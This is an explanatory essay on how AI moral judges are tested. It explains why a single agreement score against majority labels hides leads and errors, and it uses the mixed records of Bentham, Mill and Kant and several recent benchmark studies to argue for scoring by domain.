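# Trusting AI moral judges domain by domain when their record is mixed

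## What an AI moral judge is and how it is tested today

An AI moral judge is a computer system, today nearly always a large language model, that gives verdicts on what is right, wrong or permissible in cases people describe to it. Users ask chatbots what they should do about a dying parent or a dishonest colleague. Developers also build AI agents that act with little supervision, and Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that such systems must be able to identify moral reasons and act on them to operate safely in open-ended settings. Researchers have therefore built many tests of AI moral judgment, most of which compare the system's verdicts with people's.

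Suppose a tester tells an AI moral judge about a dairy farm that takes calves from their mothers on the day of birth. The judge answers that the practice is wrong, though most people who read the same case find it acceptable. The tester then describes a town that evicts a whole family because one son stole, and the judge answers that the eviction is a permissible deterrent. Most people condemn the eviction, rightly, because the parents and the younger children stole nothing.

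She has to decide what to publish about this judge. Its verdict on the calves may reflect something the majority overlooks, but its verdict on the family is badly wrong. If she calls the judge unreliable, she discards a verdict on farming that could be worth having, but if she calls it reliable, somebody will consult it about punishment. Two cases prove little, but the same pattern could run through thousands. A judge has a mixed record when it does better than people on some sets of moral questions and worse on others. The usual test would count this judge's disagreements with the majority about the calves and the family as the same kind of failure.

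### Verdicts, labels and the score

A language model produces text by repeatedly computing which continuation is likely given the text so far. To get a moral verdict, a tester gives the model a case and a question and reads its continuation as the answer. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and finds that all but one collect verdicts. These take the form of a plain "right" or "wrong", a rating, a multiple-choice answer or free text. The test sets range from eight vignettes in medical ethics to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram can be diverted so that it kills fewer people. Just over half of the papers use artificial dilemmas like this, and only a fifth use real-life cases. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, a typical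 example of the artificial kind, tests models from GPT-3.5 to o1 on scenarios about whom a driverless car should spare.

A model's moral judgment depends on how the tester asks for it. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models could not stand. A verdict therefore reflects the wording and answer format as well as the model, and a tester who changes the format may in effect be testing a different judge.

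To score the model's verdicts, researchers compare them with reference verdicts. They commonly get these from annotators, often crowd workers who do small online tasks for pay. Each annotator reads a case and picks a label, and the label most of them pick becomes the reference verdict. Some researchers use experts instead, and others use a Reddit forum where users post personal conflicts and the community votes on who was in the wrong. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 52 compare the model with some reference standard.

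The agreement score is then the share of cases in which judge and reference match. For $N$ cases, with $j_i$ the judge's verdict on case $i$ and $r_i$ the reference verdict,

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[j_i = r_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A judge that matches on 870 of 1,000 cases scores 87%. The calves and the evicted family would both sit among the other 130.

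Majority labels can be inconsistent as well as wrong. Snoswell and colleagues point out that different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and that the combined judgments may well contradict one another. For example, three annotators might be asked whether early separation causes calves serious distress, whether causing such distress makes a farming practice wrong, and whether early separation is wrong. Anna says yes to all three. Ben agrees that the calves suffer serious distress but denies that this makes the practice wrong, so he finds early separation acceptable. Carla thinks serious distress would make it wrong but doubts that the calves suffer much, so she finds it acceptable too. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority labels are yes, yes and no, which contradict one another. An AI judge scored against these labels will lose at least one point if it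 answers the three questions consistently.

### What people want a judge for

How much a judge's record matters depends on how the judge is used. Someone may consult it only for arguments, asking why it is wrong to separate calves from cows early, reading about the distress of both animals and about farms that manage without separating them early, and then making up her own mind. The judge's record hardly matters here, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who supplies it. She still has to check the facts and remember that she may have seen only one side.

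She may also treat the verdict as evidence, as she would a friend's opinion, and then the judge's record matters. Suppose the judge condemns 90% of the practices that are wrong and 30% of those that are fine. Its condemnation is then three times as likely if the practice is wrong as if it is not. If she began by giving a 20% chance that early separation is wrong, she should move to about 43%. Her estimate more than doubles, but she should still think the practice is more likely acceptable than not. If the judge condemned good and bad practices equally often, its verdict should not change her estimate.

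A person who treats the judge as an authority goes further and adopts its verdict because the judge gave it, even where her own reflection points the other way. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath described a human case of this in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. A man knows the facts about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with eating meat. His wife tells him it is immoral, so he believes that it is, and when people ask why he is a vegetarian, he cites her. McGrath calls this pure moral deference, because the wife has no facts that he lacks. Believing a history professor about which Nazi was the worst is different, because the professor knows more about what each of them did. An AI system could likewise earn trust by having better information about dairy farming, without being any better at moral judgment.

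McGrath also distinguishes the authority of someone who knows from the authority of someone who gets to decide. A research ethics board can stop a study whether or not its members judge well. If a hospital gave an AI system the same power, the system's verdicts would become binding without becoming any more correct.

### The missing independent check

Deferring to a moral expert seems odd in a way that deferring to a physicist does not. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents this contrast as a problem for philosophers who believe in moral facts. If there are such facts, some people should know them better than others, and the rest of us should be able to learn from those people. In the podcast, McGrath says that moral deference is not wrong in principle, but that moral experts are hard to find.

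She compares moral experts with weather forecasters. Two forecasters may hold rival theories of the atmosphere, but a person who understands neither theory can still find out which forecaster is more reliable by checking the weather. Customers can likewise judge cobblers by how long their shoes last. The moral philosophers Peter Singer, who reasons from suffering and consequences, and Christine Korsgaard, who reasons from Kant, will give different answers to many questions. We can compare their answers only by using our own moral judgment, which is what we hoped they would improve on. As Pierson put it to her, a person with no sense of direction can still learn whom to follow, but people with poor moral judgment will pick out experts who share their mistakes.

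One could instead judge by qualifications. Singer proposed that a moral expert reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the main ethical theories, is well informed about the facts and has time to reflect. A current language model arguably meets most of these conditions. But McGrath objects that philosophy professors meet them to a high degree and still contradict one another, so some of them must be wrong. This objection applies to models as much as to people. Cholbi similarly argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory, which makes it hard to certify an expert without first choosing a theory.

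McGrath thinks we do get some feedback on our moral judgments. Unrest in a society is some evidence of injustice. And if I find that I usually came round to your view after we disagreed, I have a reason to take you seriously where we disagree now. McGrath calls the gap between ethics and forecasting a difference of degree. But the difference is large for someone who has to test a thousand cases by a deadline, because nothing will happen before then to settle whether, for example, the calves should have stayed with their mothers.

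This largely explains why testers fall back on agreement with human verdicts. The verdicts are easy to collect and count, and another laboratory can repeat the count. In many cases agreement is also a reasonably good guide to whether a judge is right. Nearly everyone condemns torturing a dog for fun, for example, and a judge that approves of it has made a mistake. Agreement is least reliable on questions where the majority may be wrong, which are also the questions where a judge better than the majority would be most useful.

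### Moral performance and moral competence

A tester who cannot check a judge's answers can still examine how it reaches them. Haas and co-authors took roughly this approach in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, which co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained to his university's news service (UAB Reporter, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A student who has memorised the answer key can perform well without competence, and language models may do the same on standard moral puzzles because they have taken in a great deal of human writing about them.

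Haas and co-authors therefore want testers to use new cases that cannot have appeared in any model's training data, and to vary the details systematically. Some changes should alter the verdict. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, for example, but usually fine if it protects a surprise party. Other changes, such as moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday, should make no difference. Testers could check the dairy verdict the same way. If the judge still condemns the farm when the calves show no distress, or stops condemning it when the tester replaces "mothers" with "cows", its disagreement with the majority was probably luck and deserves little weight.

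Snoswell and colleagues criticize existing tests because nearly all of them present cases with the morally relevant features already picked out. They liken this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. About half of the papers they surveyed have the model justify its verdict, but none checks whether the stated justification produced that verdict.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments showing that the way a moral case is written can strongly affect how models compare with people. In the first, which used standard published vignettes, GPT-4o scored significantly higher than non-expert humans on four of five dimensions of moral competence, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. The second used new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly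 worse than people. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the reversal is better evidence about the standard vignettes than about today's systems. Tests of general ability cannot replace tests of moral reasoning either. Scale AI's *MoReBench*, which scores the reasoning models write out on 1,000 morally ambiguous scenarios, found moral reasoning largely uncorrelated with results on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

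May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he allows that future ones might be. Competence would not guarantee true verdicts, since a person can attend to all the right considerations and still weigh them badly. But it would give a tester evidence about cases she has not tried, because a judge that responds to the right features is more likely to perform as well on new cases as it did on the tested ones.

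### The working assumption

Calling the judge wrong about the evicted family assumes that some moral answers are better than others. This assumption is weaker than moral realism, which Singh defines as the claims that moral statements can be true or false, that some of them are true, and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. The assumption does not require the third claim. Constructivists, for example, hold that correct moral answers are whatever a certain procedure of practical reasoning yields, and McGrath points out that some people would still carry out that procedure better than others.

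Anyone who rejects even the weaker assumption can count only disagreements, not insights or errors. A tester could still ask whether a judge treats similar cases alike, gives adequate reasons, and stays within the range of verdicts that reasonable people accept. Snoswell and colleagues would prefer to measure this anyway, because they think moral ground truth is out of reach except in extreme cases. Only ten of the 69 papers in their survey assess whether verdicts are reasonable in this sense.

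## Moral reformers who were right on some questions and wrong on others

Real people have left records much like those in the invented cases of the dairy farm and the evicted family. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Immanuel Kant all took positions on the practical questions of their day, and enough time has passed that we can compare those positions with what most people thought at the time and with what most people think today.

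### Bentham, Mill and Kant

Bentham (1748–1832) was an English legal reformer and the first to turn utilitarianism into a system. Utilitarians hold that we should always promote overall well-being and that everyone's well-being counts equally. In a footnote to his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed 1780, published 1789), Bentham argued that the law should punish cruelty to animals, since they can suffer even if they cannot reason or talk. Parliament passed its first law of this kind about forty years after the book was printed. In his draft penal code, he extended the protection to fish and insects. But he saw nothing wrong with killing animals for food, and according to the dissertation *Bentham on the Moral and Legal Status of Animals*, he also defended hunting them and making them work.

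In Bentham's day, English courts could hang men for having sex with each other. In *Offences Against One's Self*, an essay written about 1785 and first published in 1978, he wrote that he had tormented himself for years trying to find a reason for such severe punishment and had found none. He argued that both partners were willing and that nobody else had anything to fear from them. Sex between men remained a crime in England until 1967.

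Bentham reasoned about torture in the same way, by weighing pains against pains. In an 1804 manuscript, he imagined a prisoner who knew where criminals were about to torture 100 innocent people. He thought the authorities should torture the prisoner if that was the only way to stop the criminals. He also defended torture to extract evidence in certain criminal cases, although English law already prohibited this and the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria had condemned it. He put a great deal of energy into the Panopticon, a circular prison in which an unseen inspector at the centre could watch any inmate at any time, and the intrusion seems not to have bothered him.

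Mill (1806–1873) was the second member of Parliament to call for women's suffrage, according to the online textbook chapter *Introduction to Utilitarianism*. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he argued for "a principle of perfect equality" between the sexes. He also worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in *Considerations on Representative Government* he recommended a "vigorous despotism" for peoples he considered unready to govern themselves.

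Kant (1724–1804) did worse than Mill on women and better on empire. The notes to a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, report that he gave women no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth. But in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he attacked slavery and colonial conquest. For example, he accused Europeans of bringing troops into Hindustan under the pretext of setting up trading posts. Mill later worked for the East India Company, which had done this. The Kant scholar Pauline Kleingeld argues that Kant had also changed his mind about race by 1795, so a tester would have to specify whether she was scoring his earlier or later views.

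Asking whether Mill or Kant was the better moral judge overall is not very useful, because Mill was the better guide on women's rights and Kant on India.

### Scoring the same verdicts twice

The table scores nine of these verdicts, first against the majority of the judge's own time and then against today's consensus in Western democracies.

| Verdict | Majority of his time | Today's consensus |
|---|---|---|
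| Bentham: the law should punish cruelty to animals | No match | Match |
| Bentham: sex between consenting men should be legal | No match | Match |
| Bentham: courts may sometimes use torture to get evidence | No match | No match |
| Bentham: killing animals painlessly for food is acceptable | Match | Match |
| Bentham: an unseen inspector should be able to watch every prisoner | Unclear | Unclear |
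| Mill: women should have the vote | No match | Match |
| Mill: despotism is acceptable in the colonies | Match | No match |
| Kant: some races have more moral worth than others | Match | No match |
| Kant in 1795: European conquest overseas is unjust | No match | Match |
| Agreement score, without the unclear row | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Nobody polled the public in 1789, so the middle column is inferred from the laws and practices of the time. The Panopticon is hard to score because there was no settled opinion about such a prison then, and people today dislike constant surveillance but accept cameras in prisons.

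Scored against the majority opinion of his time, Bentham loses one point each for his views on animals, homosexuality and torture. If today's consensus is right, his views on animals and homosexuality were leads, meaning that he was right and the reference verdict was wrong, while his view on torture was an error. Mill loses a point for supporting women's suffrage and gains one for his view on despotism, so a tester in 1870 who wanted to raise his score would have had to persuade him to stop supporting votes for women.

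Strictly speaking, a judge has a mixed record only if it does worse than the reference on some question, and the reference for these reformers is their contemporaries. Mill was level with his contemporaries in defending despotism, as Kant was on race. Only Bentham's verdict on torture falls below the standard of its time, so his is the one clearly mixed record here, though it rests on a handful of verdicts.

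Yes-or-no scoring also loses information. Bentham supported votes for women, but he thought the "contest and confusion" the proposal would cause was a reason to put it off, as Turner notes in *The Rise of Liberal Utilitarianism*. He ranked security above equality wherever the two conflicted. He would have said yes if a tester had asked whether women should have the vote, but he might well have said no if asked whether Parliament should grant it that year.

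### Why hindsight is an imperfect reference

The right-hand column is only as reliable as today's consensus. The essay *Whither Moral Progress?* describes how easily we can mistake drift for progress. If we chart how far the moral opinions of each past period differ from ours, the gap will shrink as we approach the present, but it would also shrink if opinion had merely drifted. If opinion had drifted back towards an all-male electorate, we would score Mill's support for women's suffrage as a mistake by the same method.

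For some rows, we have better evidence than the consensus. Women have voted for generations, for example, so we can check old predictions about the harm it would do. We have much less reason to trust the consensus on killing animals for food, because people who enjoy meat have an interest in the answer and the animals cannot object. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022) concludes that if Bentham's argument about suffering is sound, many of our present practices are deeply immoral.

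Bentham's verdict on killing animals may not follow from his theory. He excused painless killing on the ground that animals do not dread death in advance. But he also held that pleasure is good in itself, and a cow that a farmer kills today may lose years of pleasant life. Under his theory, that loss should count against the killing. He has a match in both columns of this row, but he may still have been wrong, along with nearly everyone since. *Introduction to Utilitarianism* remarks that it would be a very lucky coincidence if ours were the first generation with perfectly correct moral intuitions.

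### Does a good record support the method?

Some philosophers think that the early utilitarians' successes are evidence about utilitarianism. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill compares moral theories to scientific ones, which we judge largely by their predictions. He suggests comparing Kant's bold claims with those that Bentham and Mill made against the common sense of their time. Bentham and Mill defended women's rights, for example, whereas Kant thought it wrong to donate an organ and slightly wrong even to give away one's hair.

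Vacchablogga's *The argument from predictive success* (2019), a post on a philosophy blog, explains why the date of a claim matters. A philosopher who builds a theory today and finds that it denies women the vote will simply adjust the theory, so its final agreement with us proves little. A philosopher in 1789 felt pressure in the opposite direction. If his theory favoured votes for women anyway, then either he was lucky or the theory had picked up on something. The argument then runs as follows:

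1. Many of the bold moral claims of the early utilitarians are true.
2. The best explanation of this is that utilitarianism is true.
3. So utilitarianism is probably true.

Utilitarianism could plausibly have helped moral reformers get some questions right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, it was historically progressive because its followers insisted that everyone's happiness matters equally. Anyone who applied this to existing institutions would soon come into conflict with class and privilege.

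A person can reject arbitrary distinctions between men and women without accepting the rest of utilitarianism, and Vacchablogga offers this as a rival explanation of utilitarians' successes. It doesn't explain all of them, since Bentham's opposition to capital punishment has little to do with arbitrary distinctions. A critic would need further explanations for the remaining cases, and one theory that explains everything may look better than a patchwork. Still, the rival explanation accounts for a good part of the record, and it fits the failures better, because adding up pains can lead someone to approve of torture, while refusing to draw arbitrary distinctions does not.

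MacAskill's comparison is also unfair to Kant, as Vacchablogga complains, because it compares the best of Bentham and Mill with the worst of Kant. A fair test would sample the bold claims of each, which is hard because people disagree about what is representative. Including Kant's views on India and Mill's on despotism would narrow the gap. Even a fair sample would cover only a handful of philosophers, so the difference could be due to chance.

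The utilitarians may also owe some of their success to where they lived. Massachusetts had a law against cruelty to animals in 1641, and the clergyman Humphrey Primatt published a book on the duty of mercy to animals in 1776, four years before Bentham's footnote was printed. Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* appeared in 1792, 14 years before Mill was born. Kant's Germany seems to have had fewer such laws and books. If a whole culture was moving towards these views, Bentham and Mill may have been ahead of most of their neighbours for reasons other than their theory.

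We may also misjudge utilitarianism's record because of which utilitarians we remember. James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge and utilitarian, used *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) to attack both Mill's *On Liberty* and Mill's defence of women's rights. Few people outside the field have heard of him. If utilitarians became famous partly because their side won, counting the successes of famous utilitarians will overstate how well the method works. Stephen's case shows that a utilitarian could reach the opposite conclusion from Mill on women's rights, though we can't tell from one example how many others did.

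It is hard to tell whether the theory produced the verdicts, because people often arrive at a view first and find the argument for it afterwards. Bentham reported that he became concerned about the position of women at eleven, well before he had a theory. Mill credited many of the ideas in *The Subjection of Women* to his wife, Harriet Taylor Mill.

Bentham's essay on homosexuality is the best evidence on the other side. He calls homosexual acts "abominations" and part of a "disgusting catalogue", but concludes that the law should not punish them. If his disgust was sincere, he overcame it by reasoning. But his notes show he feared that people would accuse him of being homosexual for raising the subject at all, so he may have feigned the disgust to protect himself.

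The method did not settle the question by itself, either. Bentham had to admit that other people's distress at the thought of such acts was a real pain that belonged in the calculation. If enough neighbours were disgusted, the calculation could have favoured punishment. He answered that the disgust rested on prejudice and that argument could reduce it. A utilitarian with less faith in argument might have made the same calculation and supported keeping the death penalty.

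In *The Happiness Philosophers*, Schultz (2017) endorses utilitarianism only with reservations, because he considers some of the criticisms very serious. Utilitarians' track record justifies a weaker endorsement than his. It gives some support to counting everyone's suffering, at least on questions where the majority ignores someone's, but very little to utilitarianism as a guide to everything else.

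### What a tester in 1800 could have known

A tester in 1800 could not have looked up today's consensus. She could not have read Bentham's essay either, because he never published it, so his public record lacked one of his best verdicts. If he had shown it to her, she could have checked much of it using what people already knew.

Montesquieu had claimed that sex between men weakened them. Bentham replied that it had been common among Greek and Roman soldiers, whom everybody thought braver and stronger than modern ones. This is a poor argument because, as Bentham noted, ancient soldiers also trained harder. He did better against Voltaire, who had warned that the practice would destroy mankind if it became general. Bentham answered that the supply of food limits population, and that men have far more sexual desire than reproduction requires. Greece, where the practice was most conspicuous,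 had so many people that it kept sending some abroad. He added that if failing to reproduce was the crime, the law should punish monks first.

Our tester could have concluded that the usual reasons for hanging these men were bad, but that alone would not have shown that Bentham's verdict was right, because a neighbour who thought the acts wrong in themselves could have accepted all his facts. Nor could she have learned from his good reasoning on this subject that he might be wrong on others. His argument for torture is just as orderly, and it starts from an imaginary case, so it contains no historical claim for her to check.

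But suppose she became convinced that Bentham was right about animals. Whether she should then trust him more on torture depends on why he was right. Say she starts with three equally likely hypotheses: he judges well on everything, he judges well only where the majority ignores somebody's suffering, or he has no special ability. Assume that a judge with the relevant ability gets a hard question right 90% of the time, and a judge without it 30%. Assume also that under each hypothesis his successes are independent.

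Before she learns that Bentham was right about animals, she should give him a 70% chance of being right about homosexuality, where the majority also ignored somebody's suffering, and a 50% chance of being right about torture. His success on animals raises these to about 81% and 56%. More successes of the same kind would bring the figure for homosexuality close to 90%. But however many there were, the figure for torture would never pass 60%, because she still couldn't tell whether he is good at every kind of moral question or only at noticing neglected victims. To learn how far she could trust him on torture, she would have to test him on questions more like torture.

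## Why one agreement score hides a mixed record

Anyone can go through a handful of verdicts by Bentham, Mill and Kant one at a time, but a tester with a thousand verdicts from an AI judge usually publishes a single agreement score. A judge that is much better than the majority, one that is much worse, and one that is better on animals but worse on punishment can all get the same score.

### Leads, errors and the score

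Take yes-or-no questions that have a right answer. In each case, the judge and the reference verdict may both be right or both be wrong. If they differ, exactly one of them is right. The case is a lead if the judge is right and an error if the reference is. Let $B$ be the share of cases in which both are right, $W$ the share in which both are wrong, and $L$ and $E$ the shares of leads and errors. Every case falls into one of these groups, so

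$$B + W + L + E = 1.$$

In these terms, the agreement score is

$$A = B + W = 1 - (L + E).$$

The judge's accuracy is $B + L$, and the reference's accuracy is $B + E$. The difference between them is

$$(B + L) - (B + E) = L - E.$$

An agreement score depends only on the total number of leads, where the judge is right and the majority is wrong, and errors, where the reverse is true. Whether the judge is more accurate than the majority depends on the difference between the two. If a judge agrees with the majority in 90% of cases, leads and errors make up the other 10%, so the judge could be anywhere from ten percentage points more accurate than the majority to ten points less accurate.

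No statistic computed from the two lists of verdicts alone can separate the judge's leads from its errors. If the right answer were reversed in every case where the judge and the majority differ, the leads and errors would swap, but the tester's lists would stay the same. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about automated graders of AI agents, and adds a separate set of human labels for that reason.

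Many researchers also publish Cohen's kappa, which corrects an agreement score for the matches that chance alone would produce. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the raw agreement between human annotators on one label rose from 0.650 to 0.742 only because they had started to say "compliant" more often, so kappa stayed at 0.306. But kappa is calculated from the same two lists as raw agreement, so it can't separate leads from errors either.

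Medical regulators face this problem with diagnostic tests. When a new test often disagrees with an imperfect older one, the new test may be better or worse, and the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that there is "no statistical solution" for telling which. Agreement doesn't prove that a result is right, either. In one of the guidance's examples, two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients but are both wrong about seven of those 211.

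A perfect judge would disagree with the majority exactly when the majority is wrong, so its agreement score would equal the majority's accuracy. If the majority is right 90% of the time, a perfect judge scores 90%, while a judge that copies the majority scores 100%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same ceiling in medicine and notes that it causes the most trouble when a new device is much better than the old one.

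*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the score a model gets when fallible people check its answers. Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that are correct, $s$ the chance that people approve a correct answer, and $\alpha$ the chance that they approve a wrong one. The share they approve is then

$$r = s\theta + \alpha(1 - \theta).$$

For a perfect model, $\theta = 1$ and the score equals $s$. A tester who knows $s$ and $\alpha$ can calculate $\theta$ from the score. If people approve 90% of correct answers ($s = 0.9$), 20% of wrong ones ($\alpha = 0.2$) and 83% of all answers, the model is correct 90% of the time ($\theta = 0.9$).

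This is hard to do for a moral judge because $\alpha$ depends on the judge as well as on the people. If the judge has picked up the majority's prejudices, people will approve nearly all of its wrong verdicts. To estimate $\alpha$, the tester would have to know which verdicts are wrong, but she is using the majority's labels because she doesn't know.

### Three judges that agree on 900 cases

Suppose the tester has 1,000 yes-or-no cases, with 200 each on animals, punishment, honesty, promises and family duties. The majority is right in 900 of them. She tests three AI judges, and each agrees with the majority in 900 cases.

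| Judge | Agreements | Leads | Errors | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 80 | 20 | 960 |
| B | 900 | 20 | 80 | 840 |
| C | 900 | 50, all on animals | 50, all on punishment | 900 |

Judge A gives 40 wrong verdicts and Judge B gives 160, but both score 900, as would a perfect judge. A buyer comparing scores would have no reason to prefer A.

Suppose a town council that has always followed majority opinion considers deferring to Judge C. If it defers everywhere, it corrects 50 verdicts on animals but introduces 50 errors on punishment, so it still gets 900 right. The outcome may be worse, since a wrong verdict on punishment can leave an innocent family homeless. The council would get 950 right if it deferred to C only on animals, and 850 if it deferred only on punishment.

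In general, deferring in a domain $d$ with $n_d$ cases gains $n_d(L_d - E_d)$ right verdicts, where $L_d$ and $E_d$ are the shares of leads and errors in that domain. If all cases matter equally, the council should defer wherever leads outnumber errors. Even Judge B could then be worth consulting. If its 20 leads were all on animals and its 80 errors all on other subjects, deferring to it on animals would gain the council 20 right verdicts.

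Publishing the agreement score for each domain solves only part of the problem. Judge C scores 75% on animals, 75% on punishment and 100% on everything else. These scores show the tester where to look, but not that the disagreements in one of the two low-scoring domains are leads and those in the other are errors. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, describes the same ambiguity. A model may look inaccurate for some group of patients because doctors underdiagnose that group, or look accurate because it repeats the doctors' bias. Someone has to examine the disagreements again to tell leads from errors.

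The tester can at least publish the direction of the disagreements, which her lists show even if she doesn't know who is right. The FDA guidance compares two new tests that each agree with an older test on 552 of 572 patients. One clears 19 patients whom the older test flagged, and the other flags 19 whom the older test cleared. Similarly, two moral judges can have equal scores even if one condemns what most people accept and the other excuses what most people condemn.

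### More than two answers

Many tests offer more than two answers. For example, a judge might have to say whether reporting a dishonest colleague is wrong, permissible or obligatory. The majority may answer "wrong" and the judge "permissible" when the right answer is "obligatory". If $M$ is the share of cases in which the two differ and are both wrong, the agreement score becomes

$$A = 1 - (L + E + M),$$

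and the difference in accuracy is still $L - E$. A perfect judge still scores only as high as the majority is accurate. But with two answers, anyone who showed that the majority was wrong in a disputed case would have shown that the judge was right. With three, the judge might be wrong too.

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove that a model's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with human labels if, when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. This holds for any number of possible answers. Accuracy is $B + L$ and agreement is $B + W$, where $W$ now covers only cases in which the model and the human give the same wrong answer, so accuracy is at least as high as agreement whenever $L$ is at least as large as $W$.

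Judge A meets this condition. In the 100 cases where the majority is wrong, A is right in 80 and repeats the mistake in 20, so its accuracy of 96% is higher than its agreement score. Judge B repeats the mistake in 80 of those cases, and its accuracy of 84% is lower than its agreement score.

Xu and colleagues checked the condition on images in which people had to name the most common shape. Where the human labels were wrong, the weaker of two image models was right about 58% of the time. But those models had trained on randomly generated pictures of shapes. A language model learns from human writing, so it may well repeat a mistake that most of the writers make. Xu and colleagues recommend getting a few true answers to check the assumption, but these are harder to get for moral questions about dairy farms than for shapes.

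They also give a way to show that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. If one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement with one another. For example, if they agree 81% of the time, they are right at most 90% of the time on average. A model that matches the majority in 92% of cases is then more accurate than the average annotator, provided it also meets the condition about repeated mistakes. By this method, a 2020 model for deciding whether one sentence follows from another scored 0.919, above the average annotator's limit of 0.904.

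The method is of little use when nearly everyone shares a moral mistake, which is where it would matter most in ethics. The annotators then agree almost perfectly, so the limit is close to 100% and no judge can get above it. And beating the average annotator is easier than beating the majority, because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes.

### Domain scores in a real test

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared seven language models with human annotators on 500 short cases from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral test questions. They chose 100 cases from each of five domains. In the commonsense cases, the models and annotators judged whether an action was wrong. In the deontology cases, they judged whether an excuse for not doing something was reasonable, and in the justice cases, whether somebody's expectation was reasonable.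 In the utilitarian cases, they judged which of two options was better, and in the virtue cases, whether a person showed a certain trait. Three annotators labelled each case, and their majority label served as the reference.

| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemma 27B | GaMS 27B | GaMS 12B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.910 |
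| Deontology | 0.939 | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.888 | 0.735 | 0.806 | 0.816 |
| Justice | 0.820 | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Utilitarian | 0.919 | 0.879 | 0.919 | 0.879 | 0.788 | 0.778 | 0.505 |
| Virtue | 0.860 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.880 | 0.869 | 0.850 | 0.880 |
| Overall | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.859 | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.785 |

Gemma 12B, a small open model from Google, has the lowest overall score, 0.785. But in four of the five domains it scores above 0.8 and higher than both GaMS models, which are Slovene-centred relatives of Gemma. It falls behind them overall because it matches people on only 50.5% of the utilitarian cases, which is about chance with two options. This may be due to trouble with the answer format rather than the model's moral views. Either way, the overall score hides how much worse it does on utilitarian cases than in the other domains.

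The two GaMS models differ by only 0.001 overall, but the smaller one does better on deontology and justice, and the larger one does better on the other three domains. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, since each domain has only 100 cases.

None of these figures shows how many disagreements are worth investigating. In one justice case, a man thinks he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, but the three commercial models and both Gemma models did not. This disagreement lowers the models' scores, though a customer who has paid for his truck arguably owes the seller nothing more. The annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, so a majority label could reflect the opinion of just two of them.

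Matching labels can be misleading too. In one deontology case, someone asks a driver if he's supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. The three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators said the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while every model chose "morally wrong" as the reason. The difference could matter in a similar case. If the driver had said he borrowed the car, the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but a judge that had objected only to the theft would have no reason to reject it.

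The same shift appears across all the deontology cases, including those where the labels differ. Annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9% of their answers), while the commercial models chose "morally wrong" in 57.0% of theirs. In the commonsense cases, the commercial models appealed to respect more often than people did (25.7% vs. 18.4%) and to harm less often (34.7% vs. 41.3%).

However, people don't agree much about grounds either. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two raters as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. For the commonsense cases, the average overlap was 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model. For the deontology cases, the averages were 0.265 and 0.235. So the models differed from people only somewhat more than people differed from one another. Machidon and colleagues also acknowledge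 that the stated grounds may not be what produced the verdicts. The consistent preference for "morally wrong" is better evidence of a real difference than the low overlap is.

### An average that matched none of the choices behind it

Averaging can also make a model's moral views look more orderly than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two misdeeds was morally worse. Each misdeed violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Comparing every pair of principles takes 21 questions. The researchers wrote six versions of these questions, from severe to mild misdeeds, and asked each version in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They ran the models without a reasoning step and read the probability of each answer directly.

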